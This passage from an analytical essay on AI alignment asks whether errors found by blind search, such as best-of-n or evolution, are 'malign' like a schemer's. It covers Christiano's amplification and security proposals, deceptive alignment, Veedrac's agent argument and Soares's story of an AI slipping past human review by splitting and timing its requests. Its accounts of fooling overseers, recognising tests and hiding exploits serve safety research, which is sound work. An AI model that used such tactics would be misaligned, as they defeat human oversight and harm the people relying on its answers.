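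Best-of-n and evolution both optimise for approval without having any aim, so they separate the features. The best-of-n case is a little less certain. If a letter is like Sober's green balls, which were selected but not for being green, a strict version of the selection reading makes it benign. The evolutionary case is clearer, because the pause in Ofria's organisms spread only through its effect on the test.

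### Keeping intent as the criterion

The simplest fix is to say that a failure is malign only if it involves intent, and to accept that a search can find every weakness in its overseer and still fail benignly. This fits the traditional definition of deception and the ordinary meaning of malice. Christiano's reassurance about benign failures would then need an exception for errors that selection has favoured.

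It would also need a way to decide when a component has intent, which is difficult for language models. Dennett offered one answer by treating the attribution of beliefs and goals as a strategy for predicting behaviour. Hallgren (2026) builds on this in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treating attributions of agency as compressed models that people choose because they predict well in a particular context.

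Attributing intent to best-of-n predicts some of its behavior correctly. If the developer replaces the overseer, the system will exploit the new overseer's weaknesses, just as a forger would. But a forger, unlike best-of-n, would also exploit flaws that the sampler almost never hits, and might behave well during tests. All of this follows from the description "draw n letters and return the one with the highest score", which mentions no goal, so adding one would not improve the predictions.

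AlphaEvolve's proposer in the puzzle with three guards is a better candidate for having intent. Someone who assumed it was trying to confuse the guards could have guessed that it would switch from claiming objectivity to claiming a system error, and its notes support that assumption. Attributing intent to the proposer can therefore help predict its behavior, which isn't true of a comparison of numbers.

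But usefulness depends on who is predicting and why. Hallgren's first example is a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops, a cognitive scientist may deny that it has any agency, and a developmental biologist sees behaviour directed at a goal. Their predictions do well in different settings, and Hallgren does not think any of these models is simply wrong. That is reasonable for slime moulds, but a safety guarantee against malign failures would be less reassuring if two competent engineers could disagree about whether one had occurred.

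### Extending "malign" to whole processes

Another fix is to call a system malign even when none of its parts is. This avoids questions about minds and puts responsibility on the people who choose the overseer and the number of drafts. The survey's definition of deception is similar, since it is based on patterns that result from optimisation.

But the extension needs a limit, because every overseer has some flaw. Without a limit, a developer who promised to exclude malign processes would have to build a perfect overseer or stop selecting. A threshold would make the promise achievable, but it would bring back the odd dependence on draft numbers and rents. The developer would also need a separate measure of quality to know which side of the threshold the system was on, and if that measure were reliable and easy to use, it could replace the overseer.

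### Asking two questions instead

The remaining repair is to replace the single label with two questions, whether there was intent and whether selection favoured the error. For a random error, the answer to both is no. With the best-of-n winner and the organism's pause, selection favoured the error but nothing intended it. A forger's only letter is intended to deceive, but there is no selection because nobody scores it or compares it with others. The question containing an instruction for AlphaEvolve's guards to ignore their rules seems to involve both, because the proposer's notes describe the trick and the search kept the question for its score.

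An earlier argument over the word "benign" ended in a similar way. In 2019 Michael Cohen posted *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which proposes running an AI in a sealed room and calls it benign if it has no goals outside the room. A human operator asks the AI questions and rewards its answers, and opening the door ends the session. Under Cohen's assumptions, the AI would eventually become benign in this sense.

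Wei Dai objected to the term because such a system would still manipulate the operator's mind to get the highest reward if it could. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the system will answer no, because an operator who leaves for hospital gives no more rewards. Dai also worried that a manipulated operator might spread bad but very persuasive ideas, even though the system had not optimised for that.

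Cohen agreed that his definition guaranteed nothing about what happened to the operator. He and Dai settled on "unambitious", and Cohen paid Dai a $20 prize for the objection. Cohen still suspected that the system would be benign for its whole lifetime, but he changed the title because he had proved only that it would be unambitious. The new word describes what the system aims at, not its effects, so Cohen and Dai could argue about those separately.

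They did disagree about those effects. Cohen thought that surprising outcomes usually need optimisation pressure, so a catastrophe outside the room was unlikely if the system gained nothing from it. Dai was less confident that an effect has to be a target to be disastrous. Their disagreement shows that we have to ask whether a particular effect was selected for. In Cohen's room, rewards favour answers that persuade the operator, not ideas for spreading outside. In the lease case, selection favours a high score from the overseer, and the tenant's extra rent is a side effect.

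Once the effect is specified, a developer doesn't need a theory of mind to investigate selection. They can compare how often fooling answers appear among unscored drafts and among winners, then correct a few winners and rescore them. Investigating intent requires different evidence, such as a component's reasoning and how it responds when its first approach fails. A single label would hide cases where the evidence is clear on one question and weak on the other.

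Replacing the word "malign" with two questions makes a guarantee harder to build. Christiano hoped to exclude malign failures even in the worst case, and he would have to say whether he meant intended failures, selected ones or both. If he excluded only intended failures, best-of-n could still send the tenant the letter about clause 14(b). But a guarantee against selected failures would fail as soon as the overseer had one flaw that the sampler could hit.

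## What does such a search do to the argument that amplification keeps a system benign?

Christiano set out the inductive argument for his programme in March 2017. It starts with a person he assumes is benign. Distillation should then produce a benign model, provided that the model stays benign on unfamiliar inputs, and amplification should combine the person with many copies of that model to form a stronger benign overseer for the next round. If both steps always keep a benign system benign, every system in the sequence is benign, however capable it becomes.

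He offered this as a plan for a proof. He had formalised neither step and wasn't sure anyone could do so completely. The plan covered model-free reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training without an explicit model of the world. He saw a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that it could eventually produce benign agents as capable as any others trained that way. He added that the strategy also applied to evolution, which people had long considered very bad news for controlling AI, and Ofria's organisms suggest why.

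Christiano also warned that a system may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure may grow exponentially from round to round. Suppose each decision of an amplified system depends on ten decisions by copies of the model, and one bad decision makes the result bad. If the first model fails once in a million decisions and distillation leaves the failure rate unchanged, the rate reaches about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six.

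### Where search enters

In a later online exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano discussed how a search could exploit a security flaw in the overseer. One place this could happen is in training, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the overseer scores highly. A model that learns by imitation only has to reproduce the amplified system's behaviour. Christiano suggested keeping the trained model close to such an imitation, which he thought would be tricky but might help.

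His bigger concern was that the flaws need fixing anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and he thought a system in use would need it to be competitive. This is best-of-n applied to actions instead of letters. Amplification also does some optimising, because people look for good options when they think, and a system built from thousands of consultations does this much more.

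Search damages the induction at the distillation step. The tenant's overseer is not trying to do anything bad, so it is benign in Christiano's sense. But if its scores train the next model, that model will learn to write exact citations whether or not they are true. If the model has only picked up a habit, it is still benign on the intent reading, and the induction still holds even though the tenants' advice gets worse. On the selection reading, the step has already produced malign failures, because training favoured the false citations for their effect on the overseer. An induction about intent could therefore be valid at every step and still fail to protect tenants from bad advice.

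The flaw can also sustain itself. Christiano described a more practical version of his scheme, in which the model being trained also assists the overseer. He noticed that this version has bad equilibria, in which the model manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward then favours manipulation. This can happen without the model planning it. If the model learns to write false citations and the person asks the same model whether citations are trustworthy, it may well answer yes. Christiano suggested that the person sometimes decide without the model or consult an older version of it.

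### Can an overseer search more safely than training can?

Dai accepted that the system would need to search while in use, but thought this search was likely to be safer than the one in training. The overseer, or a model trained to act like it, would run the search and would know about the current situation. It could choose how many candidates to test and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw in the scoring. Dai wrote that reinforcement learning is "dumb" by comparison, because a designer has to fix its safety limits in advance and apply them to every situation.

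Tailoring the number of drafts to the question helps in the worked example. Suppose that 1% of drafts about obscure clauses would fool the overseer, compared with 0.1% of other drafts, and that 30% of each kind are correct. The best number of drafts is 10 for obscure clauses and 16 for the rest. An overseer that uses these numbers gets 88% of the obscure-clause questions right, compared with 85% if it always draws 16. But an overseer with that much information about its weakness could do better still by looking up the clause. An overseer without it may draw extra drafts for the questions that matter most, which is the opposite of what Dai hoped.

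*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives Dai's view some support. It points out that a model consulting copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, so amplification directs optimisation away from its own weak points. On a subjective scale, it rates the risk of exploitation as medium for amplification trained by imitation and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. But it also cautions that a model with inside knowledge of its weaknesses is highly able to exploit them.

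A search can go wrong even when a model judges its own kind of work. The online post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* gives quick results in which selecting too hard for reasoning that language models judged to be good could lower the share of correct reasoning. So Dai's argument seems right about overseers that know roughly where they are weak, but it helps much less with flaws they are unaware of.

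### An attack with no attacker to catch

Dai made a more troubling point in another discussion. One hope for protecting an overseer during training was that it would be smarter than the model and could see some of the model's thinking, so it could catch an attack before it happened. Dai replied that this doesn't help if the attack comes from the training process. The model might be thinking about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer, only because training had rewarded that way of thinking. In the lease case, someone who read the sampler's reasoning would find confusion about clauses and no plan to deceive anyone.

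Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that this was a real concern. He suggested having the overseer inspect the series of models that training produces, find where an attack began to develop, and retrain from just before that point. A binary search, which halves the range of models left to check each time, can find the last sound model among 1,000 in about ten inspections, as long as oversight doesn't fail on one model and work again on a later one.

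Hubinger's proposal relies on training being slow and continuous, so that some earlier model, once amplified, can always oversee the current one. Dai doubted that future training methods would stay slow and continuous, since people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump to the end. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if the methods didn't stay that way. Dai also pointed out that even a slow training process could eventually find every attack if it had far more computation than the model.

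The harder problem is how the overseer would recognise the start of an attack. Hubinger accepted that his scheme fails if some easily reachable strategy makes the overseer confident that an unacceptable model is acceptable, without passing through anything that looks wrong. Citing clauses might be such a strategy, because an overseer that likes exact citations would judge each version of the model slightly better than the last. Hubinger called how to look for attacks a very open question.

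### Benign parts and a bad whole

Amplification gives the search more chances to fool the overseer. Suppose an amplified overseer splits a hard dispute into 1,000 sub-questions and settles each by best-of-16, with the rates from the worked example. About 981 answers will be correct, three will be visibly wrong, and 16 will be wrong but fool the overseer. With one unscored draft per sub-question, about 700 would be wrong, so selection cuts the errors from about 700 to 19. But the overseer could have spotted nearly all of those 700 by rereading them, and it can spot only three of the remaining 19. The chance that none of the 1,000 answers fools the overseer is about one in nine million.

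The harm the 16 do depends on how the answers are combined. They may do none if the verdict only requires most of the 1,000 findings to agree, but the verdict is wrong if it requires every finding in a chain to be correct. The FAR.AI report says one adversarial answer could "infect" the rest of the question tree.

A second round of selection makes the overseer more likely to be fooled. Suppose it compares 16 complete analyses of the dispute, each built from ten sub-answers, and that a fooling sub-answer makes an analysis look more convincing than any sound one. Only about 15% of the analyses contain a fooling sub-answer, but the winning analysis contains one 92% of the time. The two levels together select from 16 × 10 × 16 = 2,560 drafts, and the result is as bad as if one search had drawn all of them. A developer who capped every search at 16 drafts, the best number for a single question,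 would therefore not have capped the combined search at 16.

The whole system can go wrong even when every copy does exactly what it should. For example, the person at the top might ask 100 copies for the strongest argument that the tenant may leave at the end of March. Each copy supplies the best argument it can find, as a lawyer would for a client, without claiming that the argument is sound. The person then reads all 100 and keeps the most convincing. The person has unintentionally searched for the most persuasive case for a false conclusion, and may come to believe it.

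Dai had such mistakes in mind when he compared splitting a task into sub-tasks to programming, where a programmer can introduce bugs. Years later, a commenter made a similar complaint that two of Christiano's proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. For Christiano's induction to work, the copies must be benign, and the way they divide and combine their work must keep the whole system benign.

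### Reliability

Christiano worked on the growth of errors in October 2016, under the name reliability amplification. In his scheme, three copies of a model discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals to approve. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If the good copies can recognise good proposals, a bad proposal should win only when at least two copies fail at the same time.

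If three graders each independently miss an error 1% of the time, a majority of them will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. In the earlier example, where each decision draws on ten others, amplification turns a small failure rate ε into roughly 10ε, and a majority vote of three turns that into about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε is below about 1 in 300. After one round of both steps, a failure rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.03%, but a failure rate of 1% would rise to 2.6%. Christiano considered the squaring a best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely.

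Voting also works only if the copies that pick good answers can agree with each other. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to single out the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1%.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) handles disagreement by letting the system decline to answer. Several models each assign a probability to every possible output, and the system aims to sample outputs in proportion to the median of those probabilities. If one of three models gives the bicycle letter a probability of 50% and the other two give it 0.1%, the median is 0.1%, so the first model barely affects the letter's chances. The method is safe if a majority of the models are trustworthy and often agree. But if two of the three make the same mistake about clause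 14(b), the third model can't correct it through the median.

### Security

Reliability amplification deals with failures that happen at random. But a copy may fail on some questions nearly every time, and one reader pointed out that voting then makes failure more likely. If each copy fails on a question 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Christiano answered that a benign copy, as he meant the term, has to be benign on every input. He treated inputs that reliably make a mostly benign copy fail as a separate problem, which he called security.

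Whether an overseer fails at random or always on the same actions matters most under search. Christiano remarked that reinforcement learning already has some built-in reliability. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, this changes the expected reward by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training will still avoid very bad actions. That holds if the failures are random for each action. If the overseer always fails on the same 1% of actions, each of those gets a completely wrong score, and a search through enough actions will find one.

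A search can find bad drafts that pass by luck as well as ones that exploit a flaw in the graders, but the lucky ones are easy to expose. If a search submits 1,000 bad drafts to the three graders, there is a 26% chance that a majority approves at least one, but a fresh panel would almost certainly reject that draft. If all three graders trust exact citations, however, the letter about clause 14(b) passes both their panel and every fresh panel of similar graders.

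Security amplification, which Christiano also proposed in October 2016, is meant to address flaws of this kind. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, rather than by the share of random inputs that do, because an input that is exponentially hard to find will in practice never turn up. The measure doesn't depend on intent, so it applies to both a forger and best-of-n, although a forger who knows about a flaw needs far fewer attempts than a blind sampler.

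Christiano wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of compromising the system. If every round doubled the difficulty, thirty rounds would raise it to about a billion times its original level, whereas adding the original difficulty once per round would raise it to only 31 times that level. He hoped that weak but secure agents could then score the results of an extensive search without compromising alignment. The starting system has to be fairly secure already, and the method removes only weaknesses inherited from people, so weaknesses added by the learning process need a separate solution.

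In 2016 Christiano also wrote that security amplification could not directly protect an overseer from the model it is training. That protection requires the overseer to understand what the model has learned. Yet when Dai later asked how to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting a flaw in the overseer, Christiano replied that he mostly hoped to use security amplification. The two statements are compatible if the model has no information that the overseer lacks. This is true of a blind search, so the remaining defence is to make the overseer harder to fool.

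### Letting no copy see the whole input

Christiano had in mind meta-execution, a method that breaks an input into small messages that point to one another. Each copy of the model receives only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer, create another copy, send that copy a question or return a reply. For the tenant's letter, one copy might receive only "conclusion [A] rests on clause [B]" and send another copy a question about what [B] covers. The second copy opens the clause and replies "bicycle storage", so the copy that makes the decision never reads the letter's confident prose.

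His first test case is a hypothetical magic phrase, "not playing solitaire", that makes the model fail whenever the words appear in its input. Nobody knows this, so the phrase can't be filtered out. Under meta-execution, one copy of the model receives only a pointer to a list of characters, which it divides into words, and a different copy reads each word. Other copies assemble the meaning, perhaps as "[X] does not have property [Y]", where [Y] points to performing some action and another pointer leads to the game. The system can therefore understand the sentence without any copy reading the whole phrase.

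Christiano then considers a harder case, in which the model fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A copy that has seen "not playing so" might guess the rest. His defence is to have the copies vary their wording at random, so that nobody can rely on them to produce a particular unusual phrase. Instead of just writing the phrase, an attacker has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to come up with it themselves.

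This turns a security problem into a reliability problem. If the random wording produces the phrase in one run out of 1,000, a majority vote over three independent runs fails about three times in a million. This works only if the phrase is rare, and Christiano concedes that little can help a model that fails on something as ordinary as "one more".

The second case is an unreasonably compelling argument, which persuades people whether or not its conclusion is true. Splitting sentences into words doesn't help here, because the system eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano would have copies judge its structure. One copy answers "does [X] follow from [A] and [B]?", and another judges whether the list of such steps should have convinced anyone. If one step was misleading, the system can split it further, as it did with sentences.

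Christiano worried about an argument that convinces a person, where an abstract account of why it convinced them is also convincing, as is an account of that account, and so on at every level. If such an argument exists, security can never exceed the difficulty of finding it, however many rounds of amplification follow. Christiano had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument of this kind. He wondered whether people could fairly call it unreasonable if they endorsed every reason for believing it.

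The lease example suggests that a wrong argument need not be exotic. "This letter cites the clause exactly, and letters that do so are usually correct" is sensible reasoning, even when a copy examines it in the abstract. It is nearly always right about a single draft, but it fails for the best-rated of 1,000 because selection has changed which letters reach the overseer, and no step of the argument accounts for that. A copy could catch the error by opening clause 14(b) or by asking how many drafts the letter was chosen from, but splitting the argument into smaller pieces does not by itself prompt a copy to do either.

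Christiano's third case is an intuition that nobody can break down further, such as an irrational reaction to a disturbing thought experiment. The system can ask the model many random variants of the question and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. This should work if the reaction depends on one particular wording, but less well if the intuition is wrong in every variant.

### Is more thinking enough?

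Christiano admitted that it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution improved security at all. Computer Go offers an imperfect comparison. The Go program KataGo resembles amplification because it combines a fast neural network with a search that runs the network many times before each move. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

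More search made KataGo harder to exploit, so amplification added some security. But the attack still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of search, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Each step uses the same network, which may explain why extra steps did not remove the weakness. The comparison is unfair to Christiano in one respect, because KataGo's search does not hide parts of the position from the network as meta-execution would. The attacker also trained specifically against KataGo, so its success is weak evidence of how soon a blind sampler would have found the same weakness.

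### After meta-execution

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". One commenter had identified a possible problem with its design. Meta-execution uses the looser form of HCH, so the person could hand the whole question to one copy and keep querying it, without anyone splitting the question up. Telling the person not to do this would restore some security but reduce capability.

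He still wanted an overseer that a cleverer computation can't trick, and he pursued this partly through an idea he called ascription universality. A question-answering system is universal, roughly, if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. "Ascription" refers to the beliefs an observer could reasonably attribute to the computation. If such a computation forms a plan to trick a universal system, the system should already know everything the computation knows, including the plan, so we shouldn't expect the trick to succeed.

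This is a natural standard for an overseer facing a model with plans. One critic objected that the definition used "belief" in too many ways, and rewrote it without the word. Best-of-n raises a different difficulty, because it has hardly any beliefs to attribute. The sampler may "believe" that clause 14(b) is about notice periods, and an overseer that knows better has the advantage there. But nothing in the comparison of scores represents the overseer's weakness for exact citations, so the overseer cannot learn of that weakness even from all the information in the comparison. To avoid being fooled, it would have to know more about clause 14(b) or about its own weakness.

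## Is a failure without intent less dangerous than a schemer's?

If a schemer had written the letter about clause 14(b), the tenant would owe the same extra rent. Any difference in danger must appear over many answers, in where the errors fall, when they occur and what happens after someone tries to stop them.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a schemer that training could produce. It has its own goal and knows that training will change that goal if it scores badly, so it does what training rewards until the threat has passed, which they call deceptive alignment. In their toy example, a robot crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, and its developers can correct it only after each of the first two runs.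 If it goes straight to B, it gets there only once, because training then changes its goal. It can reach B three times by going to A on the first two runs.

A capable schemer could recognise tests, wait until the stakes are high, adapt to countermeasures and coordinate errors across answers. Of these, only waiting for an opportunity that has never come up before clearly needs intent, because selection can produce some version of the other three.

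| Ability | One round of best-of-n | Cumulative selection | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a test | No | Yes, if the test was part of the selection | Yes, including new kinds of test |
| Wait for high stakes | No | Only if waiting has paid off before | Yes |
| Adapt to a countermeasure | Only by picking another exploit already among the drafts | Yes, by building new exploits in steps | Yes, possibly in advance |
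| Coordinate errors | Only if it scores the answers together | Only if it scores the answers together | Yes |

Ofria's organisms had no intent, but they responded to their test because their ancestors had faced it for generations. A schemer might infer from one oddly tidy question that it is facing a new kind of test. Best-of-n with a blind sampler can neither adapt to a test over generations nor infer that it is being tested. Its failures may still be rarer in testing than in real use if the test questions are easier, but more realistic questions would reveal them.

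Selection can also favour waiting, as it has in predators that lie in ambush, but only because waiting fed their ancestors. A search that scores each round separately will discard a candidate that gives up some of its score now for an advantage later. If a catastrophe can happen only once, selection has no earlier successes to build on. To wait for it, a system needs to represent a future it has not experienced and choose its present behaviour accordingly.

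Unintended failures can still cluster where the stakes are high if developers search hardest there. Suppose a law firm's system answers 10,000 questions, with the error rates from the earlier worked example. It draws 16 drafts for each ordinary question and 1,000 for each of the 100 most important ones. On average, about 157 of the ordinary questions and 63 of the important ones will get fooling answers. The important questions are 1% of the total but get 29% of the fooling answers, even though the sampler has no information about which questions are important.

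When a developer repairs a flaw, best-of-n may return an answer that exploits another one. Suppose 0.1% of drafts exploit the overseer's trust in exact citations and another 0.02% exploit its tendency to accept invented court cases. With 1,000 drafts, best-of-n returns an answer that fools the overseer about 70% of the time. Once the overseer checks citations, this falls to 18%. The sampler doesn't respond to the repair, so the improvement lasts. An evolutionary search can undo some of the improvement by assembling a new exploit from parts, as Krcah's jumping creatures did after he changed their scoring. A schemer could also hold back its best exploit until the developer has finished making repairs.

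Errors can coincide without any coordination. If thousands of advice services rely on the same overseer, a change in tenancy law could make its standards wrong for all of them on the same day. Hubinger and colleagues draw on Christiano's scenario in which society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. In that scenario the systems deliberately turn against their operators, most likely during a war or a natural disaster, but a shared flaw triggered everywhere by one event could have much the same effect.

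Blind sampling is much worse than a schemer at producing errors that fit together. Suppose a fraud requires a false invoice and a matching false delivery note, and each document comes from a separate search of 16 drafts. At the rates in the worked example, both documents will be fooling answers in about one pair in 4,000. If one such pair in 100 happens to match, the fraud succeeds in about one pair in 400,000. A schemer that writes both documents can make them match every time. A developer who scored the documents as a pair and gave extra credit for consistency would accidentally remove much of the schemer's advantage.

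### An agent as the best answer

If a system with no goals could give someone a program that has goals, a schemer's foresight would matter less. The pseudonymous online author Veedrac argues that it could in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). Veedrac imagines a language model with no wants, memory or conception of itself, which can do the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thought at a time. When a user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

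The program is a crude agent, with a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote it because it had learned to give good answers, and a program that can consult a capable model is a good answer to this question. The model was not trying to become an agent or to escape anyone's control. Veedrac imagines what could happen if the user ran the program. It might crash, or place some unwanted orders. But the model might also answer that the growing collection of programs is badly coordinated, and supply code to coordinate it. Later versions could then spread to other computers and shut down less organised copies, until they threatened everyone.

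The argument without the story is roughly this:

1. Training can make a model very good at finding effective answers without giving it any goals.
2. For open-ended requests, some of the most effective answers are agents, because an agent can keep pursuing a target when circumstances change.
3. A sufficiently capable model will therefore sometimes answer with an agent.
4. An agent that can consult such a model may be dangerous, even if the agent's own code is simple.
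5. So a model without goals can produce dangerous answers.

This can happen without the overseer making a mistake. If the user wants only to get as many paperclips as possible, the program may really be better than an online shop. An overseer that counted only paperclips would be right, by its own standard, to score the program higher. Veedrac's case is broader than the lease case because it includes answers that do what the question asked but cause harm along the way.

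Veedrac's story also relies on much stronger optimisation than best-of-n can supply. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of possibilities. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts supplies about ten bits. That is enough to find an answer that the model writes about once in a thousand attempts, but a model that writes dangerous, working agents at that rate is already very capable. In the story, nearly all the optimisation took place in training, before the user asked anything.

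Commenters on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* disagreed about how often highly optimised answers are dangerous. One pointed out that measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom produces only a harmless number. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because such a narrow task leaves little room for anything else, while a baseball optimised hard enough for speed would end the world. A commenter suggested that this is because human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow ranges, and pushing any one quantity to an extreme is likely to disturb some of the others. A letter about a lease is much closer to the measurement than to the baseball, though it is harder to limit what a very persuasive letter might get someone to do.

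### Does capability come without agency?

One reader took the post to mean that agency is independent of optimisation power. A critic in the same discussion called this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. The critic argued that people have to think both when they draw up a plan and when they carry it out, so it is misleading to imagine adding agency to a finished plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces one step at a time, based on what has happened so far. On this view, thinking of a good next step is still different from being an agent that takes it.

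The critic seems right about very capable models. A model that reliably proposes good next steps has learned to react to setbacks and keep track of a target, which is a large part of what agents do. If high capability always brings some agency, the dangerous model without goals may never exist, and looking for goals inside models remains worthwhile. This argument supports the importance of intent and gives us reason to doubt that the model in the story is as passive as Veedrac says, but it gives users no reason to think the model's answers are safe.

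A simpler reply is that somebody still has to run the program. In the story's actual ending, the user reads the code, decides not to run it and moves on. Veedrac concedes that this seems to count in favour of models without goals, because an intelligent agent that wanted the user to run the code would make it much harder to refuse. This difference from a schemer matters most when a person reads every answer before anyone acts on it.

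But people do not always read code before running it. One commenter predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. AlphaEvolve's evaluator already runs every program its language model writes. In a search like that, a harmful program can act before any person has seen it, so the protection comes from limits on what the program can reach. Veedrac also thought that banning code would not be enough, since advice can change the world too. In a variation on the story, the model only advises people who are building a paperclip factory, and its advice leads them to a dangerous new technology.

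### Does an undirected search prefer the worst errors?

A schemer can choose the error that most helps its goal, which may be catastrophic. An undirected search does not aim for catastrophic errors over harmless ones, so most of the errors it finds should be fairly mild. This is probably the best argument that failures without intent are less dangerous, but it depends on the score not favouring catastrophic errors.

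To test it, suppose one fooling draft in 100 would ruin the tenant, perhaps by advising her to stop paying rent, and that with the others she would lose a month or two. If the overseer gives both kinds the same score, about 1% of the fooling answers the system picks will be ruinous, however many drafts it draws. With 1,000 drafts per question, 63% of tenants get a fooling answer but only 0.6% get a ruinous one.

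Now suppose the overseer gives decisive advice higher scores, so the ruinous drafts score slightly above the other fooling ones. With 1,000 drafts, this raises the share of tenants who get a ruinous draft only from 0.6% to 1%, because just one draft in 100,000 is ruinous and most pools contain none. With 100,000 drafts, it raises the share from 1% to 63%. The search still selects for decisiveness, not harm, but in this example the most decisive advice is also the most harmful.

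If the overseer is instead suspicious of drastic advice and scores ruinous drafts slightly below the other drafts that fool it, a search through 100,000 drafts will almost never return a ruinous letter, because a milder draft that also fools the overseer will score higher. So how mild undirected errors are depends on the overseer. Mild errors are plausible for letters, where drastic claims tend to attract scrutiny, but less plausible for requests like Veedrac's, where a plan that takes over more resources can produce more paperclips and so earn a higher score.

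A developer can look for this by checking how the harm from answers that fool the overseer varies with their scores. The developer would learn little about a schemer this way, because a schemer could accept a slightly lower score in exchange for an error that served it better, as long as the answer still passed.

### Deception as a fact about the world

A developer might try to remove intent directly by training a system not to think deceptive thoughts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this can fail even if the training works exactly as planned. In his example, which he calls fanciful, an AI designs biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception.

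The AI notices that the laboratory takes longer to start work when it receives long instructions. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about that because it shuts down thoughts about avoiding review. It treats the delays as a technical fault. It finds that they depend on the instructions' length and novelty and have something to do with the operators, but its reasoning keeps breaking off there.

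A part of the AI that monitors stalled reasoning now translates the situation into an abstract graph, a method that has worked on other problems. Some points in the graph stand for operators, and the weights on the connections record how carefully each operator tends to check. An ordinary search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests before the large one. The AI has found a way round human review. Its mechanisms did not react because they had never operated on graphs, and making them do so might have damaged the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

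Soares's argument has four steps:

1. In some situations, deceiving the operators would in fact help a system achieve its current objective.
2. A capable system is good at exploiting useful facts, and does so by combining general methods of reasoning in new ways.
3. Training against deception suppresses the thoughts it can recognise, but it can't suppress the general methods without crippling the system.
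4. So a system that becomes capable enough is likely to find some other route to the benefits of deception, unless its developers either make deception useless or understand its reasoning very well.

The opening claim is easy to accept in the tenant example, because a false but exact citation raises the overseer's score whether or not the sampler intends to mislead. Training the sampler not to have that intent would change nothing, because it never had it. The AI in Soares's story also has no goal of deceiving anyone, at least in any form it could recognise, and it still evades its overseers.

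But the AI in the story does have an objective, to get the experiments done, and it persists when it meets obstacles. The deception comes mostly from this persistence, because the AI tries another approach when one stalls, whereas a blind sampler would keep producing the same drafts. Soares therefore gives good reason to doubt that dangerous deception requires an intent to deceive, but he does not show that it can arise without goals. His AI could probably also acquire several of the schemer's abilities.

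Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, had two doubts about a draft of the essay. He thought that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, which is different from punishing deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that he had met researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think punishing deception would be enough. He added that training for honest reports might fail to carry over to more capable systems for similar reasons. Xu also asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a graph when more ordinary routes should be easier to find. Soares called this a fair question and left it open.

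An easier route would strengthen his case, and he mentions one in a footnote. An AI decides that a task is too hard and writes another AI to do it. The first AI need not copy its mechanisms against deception into the second, and leaving them out is not itself deceptive. Veedrac's paperclip program is similar, because it also hands the work to something that inherits none of the model's limits.

It is hard to judge from a story how likely all this is. Soares points out that success with present systems would be weak evidence, since a young system may have only the obvious routes to deception and training can block those. He may be right, but then few observations of current models could count against his view.

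### When winners become training data

Developers often train the next version of a model on the current version's best answers, which can make a rare accidental failure common fairly quickly. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 with the rates in the worked example, trains the sampler to reproduce the winning answers exactly, and repeats this twice more with the same overseer.

| Sampler | Single drafts that fool the overseer |
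|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% |
| After one round of training | 1.6% |
| After two rounds | 23% |
| After three rounds | 98% |

The three rounds together select as hard as a single search through 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 drafts. After the first round, a single draft is correct 98% of the time instead of 30%, which looks like a great success. By the third, nearly every draft contains a false citation, even when nobody scores it. The sampler still may not represent the overseer, and it may have no purpose in citing clauses that don't support its claims.

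Hubinger and colleagues explain how training could go further and produce a goal. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser by this definition, although somebody optimised it to keep water in. Evolution shaped both plants and people, but only people pursue aims that they represent. If a trained model is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. The objective it has learned may differ from the one that training rewarded.

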